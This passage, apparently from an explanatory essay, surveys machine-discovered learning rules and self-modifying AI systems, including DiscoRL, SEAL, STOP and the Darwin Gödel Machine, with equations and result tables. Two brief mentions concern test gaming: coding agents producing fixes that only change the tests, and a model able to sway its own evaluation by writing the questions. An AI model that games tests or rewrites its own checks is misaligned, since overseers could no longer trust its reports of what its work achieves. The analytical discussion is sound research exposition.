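Finally, the learner must be able to gather evidence against its bias. The learners of the 1990s have an advantage over AIXI here, because every instruction keeps a minimum probability, so no policy can become completely dogmatic. But this minimum helps little with long programs. If each of the 20 integers in a five-instruction program has fallen to the minimum probability of 0.001, the learner will draw the program about once in $10^{60}$ attempts.

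## Do machine-discovered learning rules escape these limits?

The learners of the 1990s had to find each useful change by chance, then wait for rewards to show whether it had helped. When an update rule's adjustable parts are continuous numbers, a program can instead calculate how a small change in each number would affect the learner's later reward, and adjust them all at once in the direction that helps. Researchers have used this method to discover whole update rules, some of which compete with the best human-written ones. But the search runs in an outer loop, across many learners and training environments, and the designers usually freeze the rule before anyone uses it.

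### Calculating how to change an update rule

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the policy and $\eta$ for the adjustable parameters of the update rule. The calculation has three steps:

1. The learner collects some experience and uses the rule to update its policy from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
2. The updated policy collects new experience, which gives an estimate of its expected reward, $J(\theta')$.
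3. The outer loop works out how $J(\theta')$ would have differed if $\eta$ had been slightly different.

Because $\eta$ affects the result only through the updated policy, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{d\eta} = \frac{\partial J(\theta')}{\partial \theta'}\cdot\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}.$$

This product is the meta-gradient. The outer loop adds a small multiple of it to $\eta$ and starts again.

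Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and its expected reward is $1-(1-\theta)^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 1$. The learner starts at 0.2. From its experience it computes a change of 0.5, which the rule multiplies by a step size $\eta$ of 0.4. The new value, $\theta'$, is 0.4, and the reward is 0.64. At this point, reward rises at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0.4), or 1.2, as $\theta'$ increases, and $\theta'$ rises at a rate of 0.5 as $\eta$ increases, so the meta-gradient is 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6. If the outer loop adds a tenth of this to the step size, $\eta$ becomes 0.46, and the same update would have earned about 0.675. If the experience had been misleading and the learner had computed a change of −0.5, the meta-gradient would have been −1, and the step size would have shrunk to 0.3.

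Because the measurement uses new experience, a rule gets no credit for updates that only fit the old experience. The calculation also provides far more information than an evaluation by the success-story algorithm, because it gives the direction in which to change each of the rule's parameters, even if there are a million.

However, a meta-gradient describes only the effects of small changes over a limited time. In the two-cell world, slightly strengthening a memory that the policy doesn't yet use has no effect on the next rewards, so its meta-gradient is zero. The outer loop can follow more updates, including the one that brings the memory into use, but the derivatives may explode or vanish over a long series. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that designers usually cut the calculation off after a fixed length, which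 biases the result. The calculation then leaves out any benefits that appear after the cut-off.

The earliest uses of meta-gradients in reinforcement learning, from 2018, tuned components of human-designed update rules. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a program could also discover alternatives to basic concepts such as value estimates. Its method, Learned Policy Gradient, replaced the whole policy update with a neural network. The network learned its update rule from simple tasks, including grid worlds, and that rule could train agents on Atari video games.

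### How DiscoRL works

In DiscoRL, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind applied the idea on a much larger scale. The update rule is a neural network, which they call the meta-network.

Each agent has its own network, which outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and a list of 600 numbers that have no meaning when discovery begins. The agent also makes predictions about individual actions and estimates future reward in the conventional way, using a target formula that people wrote.

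The meta-network takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, including its actions, rewards and outputs, and produces targets for the agent's policy and for those of its predictions that have no fixed meaning. If the agent gives two actions equal probability and the target is 70% and 30%, an ordinary gradient step moves the agent's probabilities slightly towards the target. The outer loop can change how the meta-network computes these targets, whereas Q-learning computes its target with a fixed formula.

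The 600 numbers gain meaning because the meta-network can use them to set later targets. If a prediction helps the meta-network set better targets for the policy, the outer loop strengthens that use. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions came to identify upcoming events such as large rewards and changes in the policy's randomness.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its learning rule is random too. Hundreds of agents, each in its own environment, learn with the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform after their updates, calculates the meta-gradient and adjusts the shared weights. According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, the outer loop replaced each agent with a new one after 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, so the meta-network was trained on agents at both early and late stages of learning.

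### Results inside and outside the training games

Oh and colleagues discovered a rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games. They then used it unchanged to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. They discovered a second rule, Disco103, from all three collections. They also tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which they had not used to discover either rule.

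They report that the discovered rules beat or matched the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and that they worked with agents that had many more parameters and much more data than those used for discovery. The Atari result alone would be weaker evidence because, although every test agent starts from scratch, the outer loop had already selected the rule for its success on those games. The tests on unfamiliar environments show that the rule is useful for learning more generally, though the agents still had to learn each new game from their own experience.

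These results are much stronger than the maze results of the self-modifying learners, but they took far more resources. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of experience to reach its best form, and discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores. DeepMind has released the weights of Disco103, so anyone who wants to use the finished rule can avoid repeating most of this computation.

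### Does the choice of training environments matter?

Oh and colleagues found that performance improved as the training environments became more numerous, diverse and complex. Disco103's training set differs from Disco57's in all three respects, so comparing the two can't show which mattered most.

Gaspard tried to discover a rule without using any games designed by people. In each of his games, one random neural network determines how the agent's actions change a state of 32 numbers. The reward depends on whether the agent's action matches the action that a second random network outputs, and on a third random network's score for the next state. He kept a game only if a conventional learner could beat simple strategies such as always taking the same action. He then ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure on 16 of the games that passed, using small agents, for 225 million steps.

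He then froze the rule and trained new agents on six games that people had designed. The table shows, for each rule, the average score of five agents after 4 million steps. Higher scores are better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
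| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule in every game, so a rule discovered on random games can help on human-designed ones. It was also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of its agents scored between 271 and 284, but the other two scored 19 and 34, worse than with the untrained rule. GREMLIN's average was lower than that of DQN, a Q-learner with a neural network, in all six games. On four random games not used during discovery, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The rule therefore worked much better on new games of the same kind than on most of the human-designed ones. Its discovery run was about 150 times shorter than Disco57's, though, so the comparison doesn't show how good a rule random games could produce.

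Disco103's results are more surprising, because it lost to DQN, which is about ten years older, in four of the six games. This doesn't contradict Oh and colleagues' findings, because Gaspard's agents had small networks, received the contents of the Atari machine's memory instead of images, and trained for 4 million steps, while the published tests used 200 million. But the results show that a discovered rule can lose its advantage when the agents differ from those it was discovered with.

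The training environments also contain assumptions. Gaspard's agents see the complete state, receive a reward at every step and start over after 128 steps. A rule discovered there is never trained to handle hidden state or rewards that arrive thousands of steps later. The choice of games can therefore reintroduce assumptions that a designer would once have built into the update rule's formula.

### What still changes during the agent's life

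Disco103's weights stay fixed while an agent learns, so the rule can't by itself acquire a procedure that discovery didn't prepare it for. But its meta-network keeps a memory across updates throughout the agent's life, so the same experience can lead to different updates at different times. This lets the agent change how it learns to a limited extent.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested what this memory does by erasing, freezing or replacing it while the agent continued to learn. In Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling object, Disco103 learned well when Luo multiplied all the rewards by any factor from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after each update, Disco103 learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000, so the memory evidently helped the rule adjust to small rewards. In a simplified version of Breakout, however,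 the rule worked at all five reward scales tested, with or without its memory.

The memory can also hurt performance if it can't change. Luo gave new agents a memory from agents that had learned with rewards a million times larger. The new agents scored 0.53 out of a possible 1 when their own experience could update the memory, but only 0.02 when he restored the old memory after every update. With a memory from agents that had learned at the right reward scale, they did well either way.

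Disco103 can also recover when the environment changes, even with its memory frozen. In one test, Luo reversed the agent's observations partway through its life. Agents with a frozen memory ended with a score of 1.00, compared with 0.99 for agents whose memory kept updating and 0.33 for A2C, a conventional method. The agents' own networks were still learning, which was enough for them to recover in this test.

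Another test shows how easy it is to credit the wrong component. When Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions in Catch, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, with a lead of 0.52 over the recovery period. But DQN was training on a larger store of past experience, much of it from before the reversal. With stores of equal size, DQN led by 0.09. When Luo emptied DQN's store at the moment of the reversal, DQN's lead grew to 0.32. Disco103's apparent advantage in adapting came from the size of the store, which people had chosen.

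Luo also tested two environments without episodes or resets. Disco103 earned 0.94 in a continuing version of Catch, ahead of DQN's 0.77 and A2C's 0.006, but in a tracking task it earned 0.73 to DQN's 0.96. In DeepSea, where the agent must make a long series of correct moves before it receives the main reward, all three learners solved the 12-move version in most runs, but none reliably solved longer ones. Machine discovery therefore did not remove the difficulty of finding a rare reward, which caused many of the earlier learners to fail.

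Even with a discovered rule, the designer also has to give the agent a network with memory. In Luo's experiments, the agent took 29 steps in each copy of the environment between updates. An agent without memory that followed a fixed policy for 29 steps in the two-cell world would earn about half the possible reward, however the rule changed the policy afterwards.

### Learning alongside other learners

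An agent's environment keeps changing if another agent in it is also learning. DiscoRL's agents learned alone during discovery, so cooperative tasks test whether their rule can handle a kind of change it was not trained for. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) reports more than 1,800 training and evaluation runs comparing Disco103 with MAPPO, a conventional method for teams of agents, and with OPEN, a learned optimiser that replaces only the step from gradients to parameter changes.

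A team may improve because one agent has learned, because its partner has, or because the two have adapted to each other. Luo and Li separated these effects by pairing agents from before training with agents from after it. In a short navigation experiment, a team that included a Disco103 agent improved by 1.07 points. But when they paired the trained Disco103 agent with its partner's untrained version, the team scored 0.12 points lower than before training. The partner's improvement and the pair's adaptation accounted for the whole gain. After eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO by 0.09 points with its own partner and gained 0.13 points more with unfamiliar ones.

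Luo and Li also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. MAPPO's agents had learned rigid habits and collided with or blocked unfamiliar partners 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103. The discovered rule did better with unfamiliar partners, but training may have lowered its score with them too. On Luo and Li's measure, which is the change from each agent's score before training, MAPPO lost 9.8 points with unfamiliar partners and did 6.4 points worse than Disco103. This implies that Disco103 also lost about 3.4 points.

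Whether agents benefit from learning together depends on the task. In one set of experiments, flying agents shielded each other from the wind. Disco103 learned about equally well at every strength of shielding when its partner learned from their shared experience. It did much worse when the partner learned in a separate copy of the environment, and the gap widened as the shielding became stronger. In long navigation runs, separate learning worked better. Agents whose partners had learned separately completed 56% of tasks with unfamiliar partners, compared with 46% for those that had learned together. A rule from single-agent games can therefore work in a team, but these results don't let a designer predict how well it will work in a new team.

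### Other ways to search for a rule

Meta-gradients are only one way to run an outer loop. Evolution strategies, for example, make many random variations of a rule's parameters and use each variation to train an agent. If $F$ is the final reward, $\epsilon$ a random variation and $\sigma$ its size, the outer loop estimates the direction of improvement from the average

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\epsilon\,F(\eta+\sigma\epsilon)\bigr].$$

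Variations that lead to better agents count for more. The outer loop doesn't need to differentiate through the agent's learning, and it can score an agent at the end of its training, so it avoids the bias from cutting the calculation short. But each estimate needs many training runs. Goldie and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution often found better algorithms than meta-gradients did.

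They compared several methods on different kinds of learned algorithms. The simplest algorithm replaces one part of PPO, the penalty for large policy changes, and has seven inputs. The most complicated is OPEN, which has 12 inputs and can have its own memory.

| Method | How it works | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution or meta-gradients | Adjust the parameters of a neural network that serves as the rule | Finding a rule without a formula to start from; expensive |
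| Copying into another network | Train a second network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the rule | A cheap attempt to improve a finished rule, which sometimes works |
| Copying into a formula | Search for a formula that imitates the network | Simple rules that people want to read; poor for rules with memory or many inputs |
| Proposals from a language model | A model writes code for a rule, receives its score and writes another | Cases with few trials and a good existing algorithm to start from |

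The language model in this comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini, needed far fewer trials than an unguided search through programs. Systems that use a language model in this way typically test tens of algorithms, while the search that discovered the Lion optimiser tested 30,000 in a single run, even though it started from algorithms that people had written. But o3-mini did well only when it started from a good algorithm. Its efficiency therefore comes partly from human research, both in that algorithm and in whatever the model learned about reinforcement learning from its training data.

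### Language models that write update rules

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to get language models to produce less familiar learning rules by prohibiting several standard mechanisms, including value estimates that build on later value estimates, as in Q-learning. A language model either rewrote one part of an existing rule or combined two rules. Each new rule trained agents from scratch in five environments, with five runs in each. If it scored at least the population's average, it replaced one of the weakest rules in the population.

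The search ran for ten generations, twice with GPT-5.2 and twice with Claude 4.5 Opus. Each generation took about 30 hours on four processors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best rules from GPT-5.2 reached 0.65 to 0.69, and those from Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.37 to 0.47. The search worked best when it chose rules to combine partly for their scores and partly for how different their code was. With either criterion alone, it reached only 0.50 to 0.56.

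The best rule from each GPT-5.2 run learns a model of the environment. One, CG-FPD, uses the model to plan a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plans. The other, DF-CWP-CP, improves the policy by differentiating through the futures the model predicts. The table compares them with the best of four conventional methods in each environment. Higher values are better.

| Environment | Used in the search | Best conventional method | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
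|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Yes | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 250 | 241 | 261 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −62 | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | No | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

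Outside the five environments used in the search, the new rules clearly beat conventional methods in one, tied in one and lost in three. Sygkounas and colleagues call this competitive, which is fair for some tasks but not for Walker2d, where the better of the two new rules scored about a third as much as the best conventional method.

The scores also don't reflect whether agents kept what they learned, because both the search and the final comparison used each agent's best policy from any point in training. The learning curves show that agents often reached a good policy and then lost it. This matters a great deal for an agent that must keep learning throughout its life, though it matters little when a designer can save the best policy and stop training. The search did not reward rules for retaining good policies. When Sygkounas and colleagues added a conventional value estimate to CG-FPD,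 its results varied less between runs, but its best scores fell.

The researchers acknowledge that the new rules recombine existing mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update. The language model also writes rules only for other learners and doesn't change itself.

### What people still supply

When a machine discovers the learning rule, the designer still limits which rules it can find. The designer of the 1997 instruction sets chose the operations that a learner could combine. In DiscoRL, the limits come from the designer's choice of inputs and outputs for the meta-network. The outer loop can find new predictions and new targets, but it can't stop moving the agent's outputs towards targets or build a different kind of agent. Sygkounas and colleagues let the language model rewrite much more of the training procedure, but they fixed the policy network, the optimiser and the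 tasks.

Designers may also build in facts they know about a problem. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a learned rule for repeated games between two players. The names of the two actions shouldn't matter, so the method runs the rule twice, the second time with the names swapped, and averages the results. The outer loop doesn't have to discover this symmetry. This rule's weights are also fixed during deployment, while the player's own parameters change after every match.

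An outer loop averages out luck over many agents, but only in the environments the designer chose. If an agent's actual environment differs from them in a way that makes the rule harmful, a rule with frozen weights cannot adjust.

### Networks that change their own weights

The outer optimiser is itself a fixed, human-designed learning procedure. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) tried to do without it. Their network can change all its own weights, including those that determine how it makes such changes.

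A network has far more weights than outputs. A layer that connects 100 inputs to 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, for example, so the network must produce 10,000 changes from a much shorter list of numbers. It does this by multiplying each number in one list by each number in another. At each step, the weight matrix $W$ produces its ordinary output, a step size $\beta$ and two further lists, $k$ and $q$. Leaving out the functions that keep the numbers within bounds, the change is

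$$W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(Wq - Wk)\otimes k,$$

where $\otimes$ stands for this multiplication of every pair. The change moves the matrix's response to $k$ towards its response to $q$. Since $k$, $q$ and $\beta$ all come from $W$, every change can affect how the network makes the next one.

The weights start out random, and most self-changes will be useless. Kirsch and Schmidhuber therefore keep a collection of networks and use a method called fitness monotonic execution:

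1. Choose a network from the collection, with a higher chance for those that have earned more reward per step.
2. Run it in the environment for a fixed number of steps, during which it changes itself.
3. Add the changed network to the collection.

Changes to the weights come only from the networks themselves. This method keeps several histories side by side and gives less time to networks that do badly, whereas the success-story algorithm follows a single history.

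Kirsch and Schmidhuber first gave the networks a choice between two options, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, they had a network that always chose the better option. Hill climbing, which replaced the self-changes with random noise and kept the best result, worked equally well. When the two options swapped rewards at random times, the networks learned to switch if they received their last reward as an input.

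The harder task was cart-pole, in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. On average over five runs, the self-modifying networks learned to balance it for about 100 steps and improved faster than hill climbing. Kirsch and Schmidhuber conclude that the method had selected good ways of self-modifying as well as good policies. Hill climbing keeps the selection but replaces self-modification with random noise, so this is close to the comparison that the 1990s experiments lacked. But the multiplication may produce more useful random changes than noise does, even if the networks never get better at changing themselves. A network that used the same formula with a fixed way of choosing $k$, $q$ and $\beta$ would have tested this.

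Performance was also low. The conventional methods that Sygkounas and colleagues tested on cart-pole all reached the maximum of 500 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe their experiments as minimal and intended them as a starting point.

They also proved that self-modifying weights are not necessary in principle, because a large enough network with fixed weights and a memory can store all the variables of a self-modifying network in that memory and make the same changes there. Disco103's frozen weights therefore don't rule out deeper changes in how it learns. Whether its memory can support them depends on its size and on what the outer loop trained it to do.

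Without an outer optimiser, however, nothing would set such a network's fixed weights, so Kirsch and Schmidhuber let every weight change. People still designed the formula for these changes and the rule that gives successful networks more time. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether that selection rule is itself a very simple meta-optimiser.

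## What happens when a language model rewrites its own code or training?

The networks that Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested began by changing themselves almost at random, and selection had to find the few changes that helped. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, so it can read its own program, or a description of its own training, and propose a change that has a reasonable chance of working.

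Recent systems let a language model modify itself in two ways. Some have the model write material for its own further training, which changes its weights. Others leave the weights unchanged and have the model rewrite the program around it, often called the scaffold. The scaffold contains the instructions the model receives (its prompts), the tools it can use and the order of its steps.

### A model that writes its own training material

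A language model can absorb new information permanently through fine-tuning, which means further training on new text. Simply fine-tuning it on a passage often teaches it little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, therefore trained a model to prepare its own study material. Their system, SEAL, has two nested loops. The inner loop tries out one piece of material, which they call a self-edit:

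1. The model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage.
2. A fixed procedure fine-tunes a copy of the model on this material.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The outer loop is reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, writing a self-edit is the action, and the reward is 1 if the edit improved the copy's answers and 0 if it didn't. The outer loop trains the original model to write more edits like the successful ones. Unlike DiscoRL, it needs only the score and doesn't calculate how a small change in the edit would have affected it.

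An edit's quality depends on the model that learns from it, so rewards from an earlier version go out of date. Zweiger and colleagues therefore collected new edits from the current model in every round. They tried PPO and a similar method but found the training unstable, so they had the model imitate the best edits instead.

The test of SEAL used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and passages from SQuAD, a collection of texts with questions and answers. Each of two training rounds used 50 passages. The model wrote five self-edits per passage, and the outer loop kept the best one. The table shows what percentage of 974 questions about 200 other passages the model then answered correctly.

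| Material for fine-tuning | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped the model write better notes for itself. On single passages, these notes beat GPT-4.1's by only about seven questions, which could easily be chance. The 4.4-point lead in the second column is more convincing, especially because the training never involved learning from many passages at once.

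### What the prompt contributes

In these experiments, the prompt asked for "a list of implications" of the passage. Zweiger and colleagues also tried four other prompts, with one passage at a time:

| What the prompt asks for | Before reinforcement learning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
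| The passage rewritten in a few different ways | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| The passage rewritten as questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

The designer's choice of prompt mattered as much as the reinforcement learning. Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised the score by 9.6 points, while two rounds of reinforcement learning with the original prompt raised it by 7.3. The best prompt without any reinforcement learning also beat the trained model in the main experiment. Like the instruction sets of the 1990s learners, the prompt determines which edits the model is likely to try.

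The two contributions partly add up, since reinforcement learning improved the score with every prompt. Zweiger and colleagues put the gain at roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but their figures show a gain of only 2.5 points for the long-list prompt, or 3.1 if training stops after the first round. Part of what the model learned may therefore have been to write more, which a person can simply ask for in the prompt.

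### Choosing its own training settings

A second experiment comes closer to changing an update rule. The tasks came from ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In its self-edit, the model filled in a few settings: which of four ways of generating extra examples to use, which parts of the text to train on, the step size and the number of passes through the data.

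After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, a small Llama model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, 20% of its self-edits did. Without any fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles.

A single configuration that people had worked out succeeded on all eight puzzles, partly because Zweiger and colleagues had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. The model could therefore have done well by learning one good combination and repeating it, without adapting its settings to each puzzle. The experiment shows that reward can replace a person's search for settings, but it doesn't show that the model learned to judge what a particular puzzle requires.

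### Forgetting, cost and the need for questions

One of SEAL's tests resembles continual learning, though the question-and-answer format stays the same throughout. The model received new passages one after another, wrote a self-edit for each, and kept every update. Its scores on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse.

SEAL's outer loop did not reward the model for retaining earlier knowledge. Once training is over, SEAL also has no rule for deciding whether to keep an update. Unlike the success-story algorithm, it never undoes an update, even one that makes the model lose some of what it already knows. Zweiger and colleagues suggest remedies that include penalising such losses in the reward.

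The method is also slow. To score a self-edit, the outer loop has to fine-tune and test a whole model, and each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round with 50 passages, five edits per passage and three trials per edit required 750 trials and took about six hours on two high-end processors. Every training passage must also come with questions and correct answers. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write the questions itself, but it would then influence the test as well as the edits.

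*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) argues that a model merely altered by an external trainer is not modifying itself. By that standard, SEAL is self-modifying only if the system includes the fine-tuning procedure as well as the model. SEAL's self-edits are also narrow. A self-edit could in principle be any program, but, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, SEAL limits it to training data and a few settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

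### A program that improves programs, including itself

Changing the scaffold takes less compute than changing the weights, and it lets the model write arbitrary code. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an early system that modifies its scaffold. It starts with a short program called an improver. Given a solution to a task and a function that scores solutions, the improver prompts a language model for better solutions and returns the highest-scoring one.

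An improver is itself a program, so it can also work on its own code. For this it needs a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use the average score of the solutions that an improver $I$ produces with language model $L$ on a set of tasks $D$:

$$\hat u(I)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D}u\bigl(I(u,s,L)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the starting solution to a task and $u$ is the function that scores it. In each round, the current improver receives its own code as the solution and $\hat u$ as the scoring function. The code it returns becomes the next improver.

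The main task was to find a hidden pattern in strings of ten bits. Each string had a label that depended on whether certain unknown positions contained an odd number of ones, and some of the labels were wrong. Over the first few rounds of self-improvement, the average score on new examples rose with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The method and the first improver were the same, so the outcome depended on the model. A weak model can make the improver worse, and that improver then has to produce the next version.

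GPT-4's best designs also worked on other tasks. Zelikman and colleagues applied one of the more successful improvers, unchanged, to five other problems. It beat the original improver on all of them, by between 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem and 54 on a logic problem. Many of GPT-4's ideas, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, are standard methods that would have been in its training data. But it also proposed some kinds of scaffold that researchers introduced only after that data ended.

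Progress within a run was not always steady. Zelikman and colleagues explain that an improver can get better at the tasks without getting better at improving itself. Later systems have dealt with this problem in different ways.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent modify its own code and tested the agent on programming problems. They argue that an agent that gets better at fixing other programs should also get better at changing itself.

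The first agent is a simple Python program around a language model, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task on which the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
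3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts some of the benchmark tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, however low its score.

This is evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning. No update rule turns rewards into changes to a policy, and the language model's weights never change. The score affects only which agents are likely to become parents. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

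$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that have had few children. Suppose the archive contains an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, and two childless agents that solve 40% and 20%. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, which give them selection chances of 24%, 65% and 11%. The agent that solves 40% is the most likely parent because the system has already tried four changes to the best agent.

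The archive also keeps changes that may become useful only later. In the two-cell world, it could keep a child with an unused memory bit until a later child used it. In practice, the best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

### What the agents gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which contains real faults in Python software, and Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the share of tasks it solved rose from 20% to 50%. A human-designed agent using the same language model solved 51% of the same tasks.

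The best agents had acquired the ability to view selected lines of a file, replace a specific piece of text, and try again if a proposed fix was empty or changed only the tests. Zhang and colleagues had started with a basic agent so that improvement would be easy to see. Some of the gain therefore came from replacing a crude editing tool with the kind a programmer would expect.

On Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but the best agent solved only 30.7% of the full benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. One would expect a drop like the one from 38% to 30.7% when a system picks the highest of many noisy scores, and the gain on the full benchmark is still large.

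Three comparisons show what the parts of the system contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The fourth row isolates the effect of self-modification. In that version, agents still accumulate improvements, but the original, unimproved agent writes all of them. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require agents that had become better at changing themselves. The archive mattered more, because the system made almost no progress without it.

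The remaining 10 or 11 points are evidence that self-modification helped. A larger share of the children on SWE-bench could also still edit code when agents modified themselves (51.3%) than when the first agent made the changes (32.5%). But a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 when the first agent made all the changes. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where the results varied little.

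Some of the improvements carried over to other benchmarks and language models. The best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice as much as the first agent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent with the same model. The Polyglot agent's improvements carried over much less. They added only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, and just over one point on Polyglot when two Claude models replaced the o3-mini model used in the search. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvements as general across models, but their Polyglot results hardly support this.

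### Letting the agent edit the editor

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Darwin Gödel Machine may not work well outside programming. An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at changing its own program, but getting better at writing poetry probably won't help it do that. The paper adds that the machine's fixed procedure for proposing improvements limits what it can become.

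The DGM-Hyperagents system puts two agents into one editable program. The task agent carries out the tasks, and the meta agent proposes and writes changes. The meta agent can see all the earlier agents and their scores, and it can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. The archive works much as before.

On Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although its designers had not adapted it to coding. It did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems at predicting whether a scientific paper would be accepted and at designing reward functions for robots. Versions without self-improvement or without an archive made little or no progress. The meta agents also developed tools for their own work, such as a lasting memory and a record of how performance changed.

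The most informative experiment tested whether these meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them create agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents remained effective, and transferring the task agent and the meta agent separately showed that nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is direct evidence of learning to learn because it separates skill at improving from skill at the original tasks. The 1990s experiments with self-modifying policies never provided such evidence.

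*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes a similar test as a general standard. To tell whether a new improvement method is better than the old one, researchers should give both the same budget and compare the later updates each produces. The cost figures for the Darwin Gödel Machine show why equal budgets matter.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Their experiments were finite and used fixed sets of tasks.

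Other successors change different parts of the process. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent revises its own tools while working on a software problem, so it doesn't need a separate period of evolution. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes an agent that edits itself without a reward. It learns from records of its earlier self-edits, including the code it changed and the results of its checks. The hypothesis is that practice at diagnosing and repairing its own program also prepares it for other work.

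### What stays fixed

All these systems leave important parts of the process to their designers:

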